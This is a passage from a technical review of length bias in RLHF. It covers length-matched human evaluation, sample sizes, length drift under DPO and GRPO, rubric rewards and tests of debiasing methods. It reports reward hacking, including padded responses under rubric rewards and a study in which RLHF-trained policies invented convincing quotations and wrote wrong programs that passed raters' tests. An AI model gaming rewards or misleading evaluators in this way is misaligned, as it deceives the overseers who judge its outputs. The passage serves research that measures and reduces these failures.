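The simplest way to get length-matched pairs is to let both policies answer normally and keep only the pairs that match in length. *reWordBench* (2025) did this to check whether a more robust reward model was winning comparisons only by encouraging longer answers. It kept pairs that differed by at most 3 tokens and dropped identical ones, which left 100 to 250 pairs in each of three settings. The judge, a Llama model rather than a person, preferred the more robust reward model's answers in 58%, 57% and 52% of pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is 6 to 10 points, so 52% is no evidence of an improvement, and 58% and 57% are weak evidence.

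Selecting pairs of equal length works badly when debiasing has changed length a lot. Suppose the debiased policy's answers average 150 tokens and the original's average 300, each with a standard deviation of 50. If the lengths are independent and normally distributed, only about 25 pairs in 1,000 fall within 20 tokens of each other. The answers in those pairs average about 225 tokens. Only about 7% of the debiased policy's answers are that long, and about the same share of the original's are that short.

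So the matched pairs are unusual for both policies. The debiased policy may have written 225 tokens because it rambled, and the original because it left out its usual padding. The test would then compare unusually wordy answers from the debiased policy with unusually concise ones from the original, and could miss the improvement in typical answers.

The prompts that yield equal-length pairs may be unusual too. Suppose 950 of 1,000 prompts are open questions, where the lengths never match and readers prefer the debiased answer 60% of the time. The other 50 ask for a sonnet, where the lengths always match and readers prefer the debiased answer 45% of the time. The matched test would give 45%, although the figure over all prompts is 59%. Drawing many answers per prompt and pairing those closest in length would keep more of the open questions in the test, but the answers would still be atypical.

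Researchers can instead tell both policies to write, for example, 200 tokens. This keeps every prompt but changes how the policies behave. The original policy may stop padding when given a limit, and then researchers learn little from the test about the answers it normally gives.

Models also follow such instructions imperfectly. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that models misjudge the length of their own text more as the text gets longer. If researchers discard the answers that miss the target, they are again matching by selection, and the prompts dropped with those answers may be the hard ones.

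### How many pairs it takes

Suppose people prefer the debiased policy's answer in a share p of decided pairs, meaning pairs that aren't ties. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing p from 50% at the 5% significance level, a study needs about this many decided pairs:

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

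| True preference (%) | Decided pairs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 52 | 4,900 |
| 55 | 780 |
| 60 | 190 |
| 65 | 85 |

If a fifth of pairs are ties, researchers need 975 pairs to get 780 decided ones. With the policies above, one pair in 40 matches in length by chance, so they would need about 39,000 prompts to get 975 matched pairs.

Disagreement between raters further increases the number of pairs needed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If each rater independently picks the better answer with the same probability, that probability is about 84%. A policy whose answers are better on 60% of prompts would then get only about 57% of the votes, and the study would need about 420 decided pairs instead of 190. Extra votes on each pair reduce this noise, but three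 votes on each of 260 pairs are less informative than one vote on each of 780, because they cover fewer prompts and answers.

### What researchers have done

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to separate length from quality in human judgments, using a regression instead of matched pairs. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and paid people to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. To limit the influence of length, they kept only posts whose original summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. The policies still learned to write longer summaries than the originals, because the raters preferred longer ones.

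The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the votes, with a term for each policy and one for the logarithm of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected preference at equal length, much as style control later did for Arena votes. The adjustment lowered the preference for the trained policies over the human summaries by about 5 points, to about 65% for the largest policy. Length explained about a third of that policy's advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

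In the same paper, a test on news articles shows that the result can depend on the length at which texts are compared. Raters scored an article's first three sentences 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summary 5.54, but the three sentences were about 50% longer. A linear regression predicted that cutting them to the reference's length would lower their score to 5.68, leaving a gap of 0.14. Quality rose more slowly with length for the references, so lengthening them instead would raise their score only to about 5.77, leaving a gap of 0.46. Both comparisons are at equal length, so a study with matched pairs should report the length it used.

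Shen and colleagues asked people to compare answers from their debiased policy, which wrote the ungrammatical proverb sentence quoted earlier, with answers from other models, but didn't match the answers for length. Counting ties as half a win, the debiased policy won 57.5% of comparisons against the policy trained on an ordinary reward model and 54.2% against the model from which training started.

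The first result is more convincing because the debiased policy's answers were about 15% shorter on average, so a preference for long answers would have counted against them. In the second, they were about 14% longer than the starting model's answers, so the same preference could explain the win. Shen and colleagues say only that the number of samples was limited. Reliably detecting preferences of these sizes would take about 350 decided pairs for the first result and 1,100 for the second.

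*ODIN* (2024) came closer to a matched test of a debiasing method. Its reward model has two outputs, one of which learns to follow length and is not used to train the policy. The researchers compared three pairs of policies with similar average lengths, around 220, 238 and 265 tokens. In each pair, one policy was trained with *ODIN* and the other with an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. Eight college students compared the answers in random order, with ties allowed and at least three ratings per comparison. They preferred the *ODIN* policy in all three pairs, by a wider margin at greater lengths.

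Two policies with the same average length can still give answers of very different lengths to the same prompt. In one of the paper's examples, which may not come from the policies in the human study, an *ODIN* policy takes 18 tokens to object to a request for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9, and a length-penalised policy takes 69. Raters also had guidelines to value brevity and directness, so they may have rewarded the shorter answer in such pairs. Each comparison between policies used only 60 prompts, enough to detect a preference of about 68% or more.

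More recently, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deliberately changed the length of some answers. Practising lawyers first compared answers to 30 legal tasks, written by Claude Opus 4.6 under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers chose the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but those answers also tended to be longer. The researchers therefore regenerated the lower-quality answer in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and collected 300 more judgments from returning lawyers.

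Reversing which answer is longer separates the effect of quality from the effect of length. For example, if the better answer wins 68% of the time when it is longer and 44% when it is shorter, the midpoint is 56%. Quality adds 6 points to the 50% expected by chance, and length adds or subtracts 12, so length accounts for two thirds of the original 18-point advantage. This assumes that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes. Under this kind of assumption, Yang and colleagues estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better answers was associated with length.

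They don't call all of this bias, because careful legal work may need the extra length to cover exceptions, and the regenerated answers may also have gained useful content. But even specialists with a median of ten years' experience seem to respond strongly to length or to what usually comes with it, so researchers still need to match answers for length when their raters are experts.

*When More Words Say Less* (2026) also tried to separate length from content by asking people to compare image descriptions with edited versions, including deliberately verbose ones. Neither study compared a debiased policy with the original.

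Published tests of debiasing methods very rarely include human comparisons on pairs individually matched for length, and none of the tests described here meets the full design. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, evaluate bias fitting by accuracy on longer and shorter responses, length-controlled win rates and the lengths of the selected responses. AdapAlpaca matches lengths, but mainly for a language-model judge. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, build pairs of similar length and different content, but use them to train a reward model.

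### What equal length leaves uncontrolled

Two answers of 200 tokens can still differ in formatting, tone and confidence, and a debiasing method may have changed any of these. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confidence distorts human ratings. They had language models answer the same kinds of request assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

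Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They marked cautious answers as wrong more often than ordinary ones, even though the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. Assertiveness correlated with the overall quality score at 0.68. This could partly be because good answers sound more confident, but the comparison with the researchers' own checks suggests that confidence also makes mistakes harder to notice.

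The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, so this experiment didn't separate tone from length. But it does show how a matched test could go wrong, because if debiasing leads a policy to replace its caveats with confident claims, its answers may win at equal length while containing more errors. This matters because, as described earlier, a length penalty led a small Llama policy to state higher confidence while its accuracy fell.

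People also find it hard to judge one quality at a time. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. They rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, though the instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. An overall impression can therefore affect how people answer even a specific question about errors.

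Training on human feedback may make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained policies to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgments.

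| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training (%) | Wrong outputs approved after training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last two columns use only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a different mix of questions. Lack of effort by the raters doesn't explain it either, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

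The trained policies had become better at supporting wrong answers. On the stories, they invented more convincing quotations and argued more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. None of this requires a longer answer, so matching answers for length wouldn't prevent it.

It is much less certain how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the training unrealistic. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was never given the story. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward arguments for sounding plausible.

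When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer Llama model that could fit them in its context, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Accuracy stayed close to chance when they used the newer model with the stories still cut short, so the missing text mattered a great deal. They reran only the story questions with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. The original experiment remains good evidence that people can approve more answers without the answers getting better, but it isn't good evidence that normal training usually causes this.

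### Experts, fact-checking and time

The obvious way to reduce raters' mistakes is to use better raters and give them more time. Raters in Wen and colleagues' study had three minutes, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. More time would probably have prevented many of the mistakes, although hurried raters may judge more like people using a chatbot.

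High agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right. On the programming task, Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgments but only 0.49 between people's judgments and correctness. If a confident tone or a few passed tests mislead raters in the same way, their agreement goes up.

Experts help most when researchers make sure they are judging the right thing. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work, and the raters matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time. But a detailed scoring guide isn't always better than a simple choice between two answers. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took a median of 4.7 minutes per answer when they scored against a list of criteria, compared with 1.9 minutes per pair when they picked the better answer. With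 the criteria, the answer with the higher intended quality scored higher only 54.2% of the time.

That comparison probably overstates the advantage of the simple choice. If two thirds of its 17-point advantage over chance was associated with length, about 6 points remain, not much more than the 4 points from scoring. This estimate is rough because length may have helped the scores as well, but it suggests that simple choices are fast partly because annotators rely on length.

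Fact-checking addresses hidden errors more directly. Specialists can check the claims in each answer before other raters see it, and researchers can report accuracy separately from preference. A policy that wins 55% of matched pairs but makes more factual errors hasn't clearly improved.

These studies take many hours of work, which may be why they are so rare. At the lawyers' pace of 1.9 minutes per choice, one vote on each of 780 pairs takes about 25 hours. With three raters per pair and ten minutes per judgment, it takes 390 hours, not counting fact-checking.

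## Response length over the course of training

Response length is much easier to measure than human preference, because a training script can record it at every step. Length drift has several possible causes, so researchers need other measurements to interpret it, though some papers treat a flat length curve as a sign that debiasing worked.

### What to log

Researchers should measure the following at regular training steps, on a fixed set of test prompts with fixed sampling settings, so that a change of prompts doesn't look like drift:

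- Mean and spread of length. If half the responses shrink from 100 tokens to 50 and the other half grow from 300 to 350, the mean stays at 200 while the standard deviation rises from 100 to 150.
- Share of responses cut off at the token limit. Once many responses reach the limit, the mean can hardly rise, however much more the policy would have written.
- Average reward. If length grows while reward stays flat, the reward is a less likely cause.
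- KL divergence from the reference policy. A policy that has barely moved will have stable length however biased its reward is.

If the questions have known answers, it also helps to record length separately for right and wrong responses, because some training algorithms affect the two differently.

### Dividing up a rise in reward

Suppose that before training, half of a policy's responses are short and score a reward of 1.0, and half are long and score 2.0, so the mean reward is 1.5. After training, 10% are short and score 1.1, and 90% are long and score 2.1, so the mean is 2.0. Short and long responses each scored only 0.1 higher than before. The other 0.4 of the 0.5 increase came from the policy writing long responses more often.

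With any number of length groups, the rise in mean reward is the sum of two parts:

- improvement at a given length = sum of (average share × change in reward)
- shift in length = sum of (average reward × change in share)

Each average is the mean of the values before and after training. In the example, the first part is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the second is 1.05 × (−0.4) + 2.05 × 0.4 = 0.4.

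In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of analysis to three policies. They trained each one from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model using PPO (proximal policy optimization), which was then the standard algorithm for RLHF. The preferences came from human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and automatically generated dialogue pairs (RLCD). They grouped responses by length into 20-token ranges and averaged the change in reward within each range.

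| Dataset | Mean length, before and after (tokens) | Rise in reward | Rise at a given length | Share of rise at a given length (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53 |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27 |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. This estimate is not very reliable, because it depends on comparing responses of similar length from before and after training, and the two sets hardly overlapped in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the run with a KL penalty three times as strong, which held the mean response length to 120 tokens. The share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15%, which is still small.

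The Stack result probably understates the effect of length. The test responses had a limit of 256 tokens and averaged about 257, so nearly all of them must have hit the limit. The policy therefore had little room to gain reward by writing more.

This method divides up reward but doesn't measure quality. Some of the reward for longer answers may be deserved, and an increase in reward at a given length may come from another spurious feature, such as bold text.

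### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues also trained policies without a reward model. The reward was 1 − |length / target − 1|, which peaks when a response reaches the target length, set between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. A panel of simulated annotators built from OpenAI models then compared the trained policies' responses with the starting model's.

| Method | WebGPT win rate (%) | Stack win rate (%) | RLCD win rate (%) |
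| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward model | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Length-only reward | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53 | 58 | 51 |
| Longest of eight responses from the starting model | 48 | 57 | 52 |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward models. A preference for long answers among annotators can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive text, so the policy has to write more descriptively to produce longer responses.

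These results are from 2023. The WebGPT reward model agreed with human choices only 61.5% of the time, and several newer reward models penalise padding in maths, as described earlier. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current training runs, but the method of dividing up the reward still works.

### Growth caused by the task or the reward

Responses may get longer during training because the task requires it. A policy that learns to check its work will write more, and capping the length of its responses would make them worse. Length may also grow because the reward favors longer responses, which is the likely cause in the experiments above. When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy to be harmless instead of helpful, the correlation between reward and length was about −0.3, and the responses didn't get longer.

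A third possibility is that the training algorithm itself lengthens responses.

### Growth caused by DPO

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over the tokens of a response. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that this makes DPO sensitive to length even without any bias in the judges' choices.

For example, suppose the average contribution per token is 0.010 in the preferred response and 0.005 in the rejected one. If the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the sums are 2.0 and 0.5, so the preferred response leads by 1.5. If the lengths are swapped, both sums are 1.0 and the lead disappears, although the per-token averages haven't changed.

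Lu and colleagues argue that pairs with a longer preferred response have more influence on training. I don't think their argument is conclusive, because DPO also gives less weight to pairs that the policy already ranks confidently, which works in the opposite direction. Their experiments are better evidence for this claim.

Researchers trained a Tülu 2 model with 13 billion parameters on two sets of 27,000 pairs. The preferred response was always the longer one in the first set and the shorter one in the second. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 after training on the first set and 40.6 after training on the second. The researchers then changed the algorithm to sample the same number of tokens from both responses in a pair. This barely affected the first score but raised the second to 49.7.

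The effect on length was smaller. On the full dataset, ordinary DPO lengthened the model's answers from 262 tokens to 372, and the modified version lengthened them to 339. The modification therefore removed about 30% of the growth. The rest presumably came from the data or something else in the training.

DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. With the same preference data, a Llama 3 chat model's answers went from 421 tokens to 422. Lu and colleagues think this is because the model had already been through extensive preference training. A flat length curve may reflect the starting model rather than the debiasing method, so researchers need to train the same model without debiasing for comparison.

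### Growth caused by GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm often used to train models to reason. It samples several responses to each question from the policy, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. In its original form, it also divides each response's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the response.

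Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that dividing the training signal by response length discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. If two wrong answers each get a signal of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. The policy therefore drifts towards long wrong answers. Among right answers, training favours short ones.

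Responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero grew steadily longer during training, and many took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's division by response length may account for some of the growth. Removing it, along with a second normalisation, stopped wrong answers from getting longer and did not reduce reasoning performance. They also found the same division in several popular open-source versions of PPO, so the problem is not limited to GRPO.

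Papers disagree about how large the effect is. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation with its finding that training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) agrees that low accuracy should lengthen responses and high accuracy should shorten them, but considers the overall effect in GRPO minor because right and wrong responses roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that limits updates per response instead of per token.

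Logging the lengths of right and wrong answers separately helps show why responses are getting longer. If only the wrong answers get longer, the algorithm is a likely cause. The answers compared should be to the same question, since hard questions tend to produce answers that are both longer and more often wrong.

### Length growth under rubric rewards

Many recent training runs use rubrics instead of a single learned score. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as "lists at least three symptoms", and a language model called the verifier checks which criteria the response meets. Responses still get longer during this training, even though checking specific criteria looks less vulnerable to padding than judging general quality.

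In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong verifier. Other language models then rated the responses from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics.

| Subject and verifier | Growth in length | Change in overall rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine, weak | 4.1× | −2.26 |
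| Medicine, strong | 2.8× | −0.95 |
| Science, weak | 2.4× | −1.65 |
| Science, strong | 1.6× | −0.31 |

All four policies wrote longer responses and got worse ratings. Within each subject, the policy whose responses grew more also had the larger drop in ratings. But the science policy with the weak verifier had a larger drop than the medical policy with the strong verifier, even though its responses grew less, so growth in length isn't a reliable way to rank runs by how much training harmed them.

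For the medical policy with the strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original policy on 78.4%. Completeness rose by about 1 point, factual correctness fell by 0.85, and conciseness fell by 2.9.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and under 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt during training and found that length had a correlation of 0.53 with scores on the first kind of criterion and roughly zero with scores on the second. They note that this doesn't establish a cause. The judges weren't neutral about length either, because they were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That's a sensible standard for medical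 advice, but it probably widened the gap.

Some of the added length may have been useful. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the same policy's score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 as its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,400 characters. After that, the score levelled off while length increased slightly. Judges without the rubrics rated the final answers slightly worse overall than the original ones, so this improvement is uncertain.

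*QUBRIC* (2026) similarly reports that responses grew 56% longer and used 114% more hedging language over training, while reward on prompts outside the training set declined. The increase in length and the fall in reward are good evidence of padding when taken together, but neither would be on its own.

### Flat length without better answers

A developer can flatten the length curve without removing any bias. The crudest way is to set a low token limit, which cuts off long answers without reducing the policy's tendency to produce them. A high share of responses hitting the limit would be a sign of this.

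Response length is less useful for detecting when a length penalty has failed. If one penalty leaves responses growing and a larger one makes them shrink, some value in between will probably keep the average length about constant, whether or not the answers improve. In the run by Lamparth and colleagues described earlier, a penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate.

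Holding the policy close to its starting point also limits length. Singhal and colleagues' stronger KL penalty nearly halved the average answer on WebGPT, from 230 tokens to 120, but the resulting policy won only 45% of comparisons with the ordinary policy. On RLCD, a length penalty cut the average from 94 tokens to 72, and the policy won 44%. The simulated annotators may have favoured longer answers, so the loss of quality could be smaller than these win rates suggest. On the other two datasets, the length penalty kept the reward from rising during training, so the policy learned little from the reward model.

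Very short answers can get a good win rate. Lu and colleagues tested SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages over tokens instead of summing, on a small Pythia model. Its dialogue answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO, and GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's answers 79% of the time, versus 74% for DPO. Many of SimPO's answers left out necessary content. In one case, the response that human labellers preferred offered to provide some links, and the SimPO policy wrote only "Sure!" On summaries, where missing content is easier to notice, SimPO's win rate was 33%.

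A drop in response length can also be a problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shrank responses almost to nothing, as the policy learned to answer without reasoning first. With a richer reward and no length penalty, responses grew out of control. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a maths policy whose responses became much shorter when a language model supplied the reward. Penalising answers that were too short raised the policy's best validation accuracy by 4.7%.

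### Plotting quality against length

A better approach is to train many policies with each method under different settings and plot each policy's quality against its average length. If one method's policies score higher than another's at the same length, longer answers can't easily explain the difference.

*ODIN* used such a plot for its main evaluation. The correlation between its reward model's scores and response length was almost zero, at −0.03. But the paper also reports accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the longer response and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Those figures imply that the debiased reward model scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model, while people preferred the longer response in 66%. It was therefore well worth testing how policies trained on this reward behaved.

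The researchers trained policies from Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, using PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax. They varied settings such as the learning rate and KL penalty. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 prompts with Vicuna's, and the researchers computed

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons

This is not a win rate. A policy that wins 40%, loses 20% and ties the rest scores 70.

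*ODIN* plotted a Pareto frontier for each method, joining the policies for which no other policy scored at least as high with answers at least as short. The *ODIN* frontier was above those of the ordinary reward models wherever answers averaged 210 tokens or more. A length penalty also raised the frontier, but by less.

Such a plot lets readers compare methods at the same length. If method A scores 60 at 240 tokens, and method B scores 55 at 240 tokens and 60 at 280, then A is 5 points better at 240 tokens and needs 40 fewer tokens to reach 60. Readers can't compare the methods at lengths where only one of them has policies.

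The slope of a frontier is less informative than it looks. The frontier always rises with length, because a longer policy is included only if it scores higher than every shorter one. The judge may also favour long answers. That bias mostly cancels out when comparing two methods at the same length, but not when comparing a short policy with a long one.

Lu and colleagues drew a related plot for single training runs, with a point for each pass through the data. Under DPO, answers grew longer with each pass, while under their modified version, scores rose and length stayed fairly stable. This kind of plot shows length drift and quality together and takes much less compute, but it can't show whether ordinary DPO would have done better with different settings.

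### How the choice of runs distorts a frontier

A frontier includes only the policies with the best scores, so it favors policies that scored well by chance. With 300 prompts, and a fifth of comparisons tied, the standard error of *ODIN*'s win score is about 5 points. Some of that error is common to all policies, because they answer the same prompts. Suppose the rest has a standard deviation of 3 points. Among equally good policies of similar length, the highest-scoring of 5 will then score about 3.5 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 20 about 5.6. A method with 20 runs therefore has an advantage of about 2 points over an equally good method with 5.

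Some reported improvements are about that size. For instance, *ODIN* reports that a tighter limit on each PPO update raised the frontier by around 2.5 points.

If a researcher tunes a new method carefully but runs the baseline with only a few standard settings, the new method's frontier will probably be higher even if the two methods are equally good. Choosing the best of several checkpoints from each run has a similar effect, unless every method gets the same number of checkpoints.

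In *ODIN*'s main comparison, the baselines had a larger search over training settings, including runs with length penalties and limits on the reward, which makes *ODIN*'s lead more convincing. The researchers had less computing power left to test the length penalty by itself, so they compared all methods on the same smaller set of settings. For most runs, they evaluated the checkpoint at step 500, the last checkpoint, and the one with the highest reward.

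Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, used the same kind of plot for a causal reward model. During training, they sorted responses into length groups and penalised the reward model when the distribution of its scores differed between groups. Both versions of their method had a higher frontier than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Their method was also ahead on a smoothed curve drawn through all the runs, which is a useful check because one lucky run can raise a frontier but hardly moves an average.

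An even better check is to pick the frontier policies on one set of prompts and rescore them on another. *ODIN*'s human study partly did this by having people rather than GPT-4 judge policies from the frontier, but it took its prompts from the same set used to choose the policies.

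## Debiasing methods re-tested on several measures

A debiasing method can succeed on one measure and fail on another. In the clearest example, Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two length corrections on five reward models. The calibration by Huang and colleagues subtracts the typical reward for a response's length. The correction from *One Bias After Another* removes a direction linked to length from the reward model's activations. Three of the researchers who ran the re-test also wrote *One Bias After Another*, so only their test of calibration is independent.

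### Two corrections under best-of-64

The re-test used the sets of 64 responses per prompt described earlier, covering 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 grade-school maths questions. The researchers fitted both corrections on other prompts, then selected the response that each reward model scored highest, with and without each correction. On the AlpacaEval prompts, a judge compared the response selected with the correction against the one selected without it. This gave a length-controlled win rate, where 50% means the correction made no difference. On the maths questions, the researchers counted correct answers.

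As noted earlier, calibration nearly removed the pooled correlation on the AlpacaEval prompts, but the within-prompt correlation grew slightly in average size. The results for each reward model varied much more:

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, before | After calibration | After activation correction | Win rate, calibration (%) | Win rate, activation correction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
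| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

Calibration subtracts the same curve for every prompt, and it left all four newer reward models giving higher scores to shorter answers to the same prompt. The activation correction moved the within-prompt correlation toward zero for every reward model. It did better on this measure because the researchers built it from long and short responses to the same prompt.

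Within-prompt correlation doesn't predict the win rate well either. Calibration distorted Skywork-Qwen-0.6B the most, yet that model's picks improved slightly. The activation correction brought the AllenAI model's correlation almost to zero, but its picks got worse and had the lowest win rate in the table. Perhaps the direction linked to length also carried information about quality in that model, but nobody has tested this.

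On the maths questions, calibration pushed the four newer models the other way, towards longer answers.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, before | After calibration | After activation correction | Accuracy, before (%) | Accuracy, calibration (%) | Accuracy, activation correction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 36.4 |
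| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 | 71.5 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 65.7 |

A likely reason is that harder questions get longer solutions and lower scores. The curve through all the questions then slopes down, so subtracting it raises the reward for longer solutions, even between two solutions to the same question.

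The AllenAI model lost 3.6 points of accuracy, or about 29 questions. Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation shifted almost as much, but its accuracy did not fall. The activation correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, the oldest and weakest of the five models.

Most of these effects are small. With calibration, win rates range only from 48.2% to 51.2%. Most of the differences from 50% are statistically significant, but another judge model could easily reverse some of them. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that length-controlled win rates still vary with length, so a correction could get a lower win rate just because it changes the length of the selected answers.

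Neither Lamparth and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tuned the calibration for each reward model. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted the whole curve because that brings the pooled correlation to about zero. Subtracting about 1.4 times the curve worked best on RewardBench, but on these AlpacaEval prompts it would probably have pushed the newer models even further towards short answers. Subtracting less than the whole curve might have helped there.

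The original results for calibration were much better. Huang and colleagues labeled preference data with calibrated rewards, then trained policies on it with DPO. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, compared with DPO on uncalibrated rewards, this raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for two Llama 3 setups and about 7 points for two Gemma 2 setups. It also recovered part of the drop that ordinary DPO had caused on eight other benchmarks.

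Both sets of results could be right. Huang and colleagues used an earlier generation of reward models and found that calibration helps most when the original bias is strong. They also trained policies, whereas best-of-64 only selects among answers from an untrained policy. But length-controlled win rates seem to be too high for concise answers, as the human votes with length-matched references suggested, and this may have raised the calibrated policies' scores. The eight benchmarks are also reported only as an average, which could hide a loss on one of them, like the AllenAI model's loss in maths.

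### Balancing the training data

Developers can try to remove the length bias from the preference data instead of correcting scores afterwards. Singhal and colleagues tried this on the three datasets from their study of PPO. For example, if 500 pairs had a preferred response about 20 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 300 had one about 20 tokens shorter, they would drop 200 of the 500.

Another method tested, random pairing, adds training pairs in which a rejected response to the right prompt ranks above a preferred response to a different prompt. This trains the reward model to favor relevant responses and doesn't target length directly.

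They measured each reward model's within-prompt correlation on eight responses per prompt. They then trained policies and had simulated annotators compare these policies with the one trained on the ordinary reward model.

| Dataset and training data | Accuracy (%) | Within-prompt correlation | Policy's average length (tokens) | Preferred to ordinary policy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT, ordinary | 61.5 | 0.72 | 230 | – |
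| WebGPT, balanced | 52.6 | −0.13 | – | – |
| WebGPT, random pairing | 62.5 | 0.35 | 139 | 49 |
| Stack, ordinary | 70.0 | 0.55 | 257 | – |
| Stack, balanced | 61.9 | −0.09 | 148 | 57 |
| Stack, random pairing | 72.6 | 0.37 | 256 | 58 |
| RLCD, ordinary | 80.0 | 0.67 | 94 | – |
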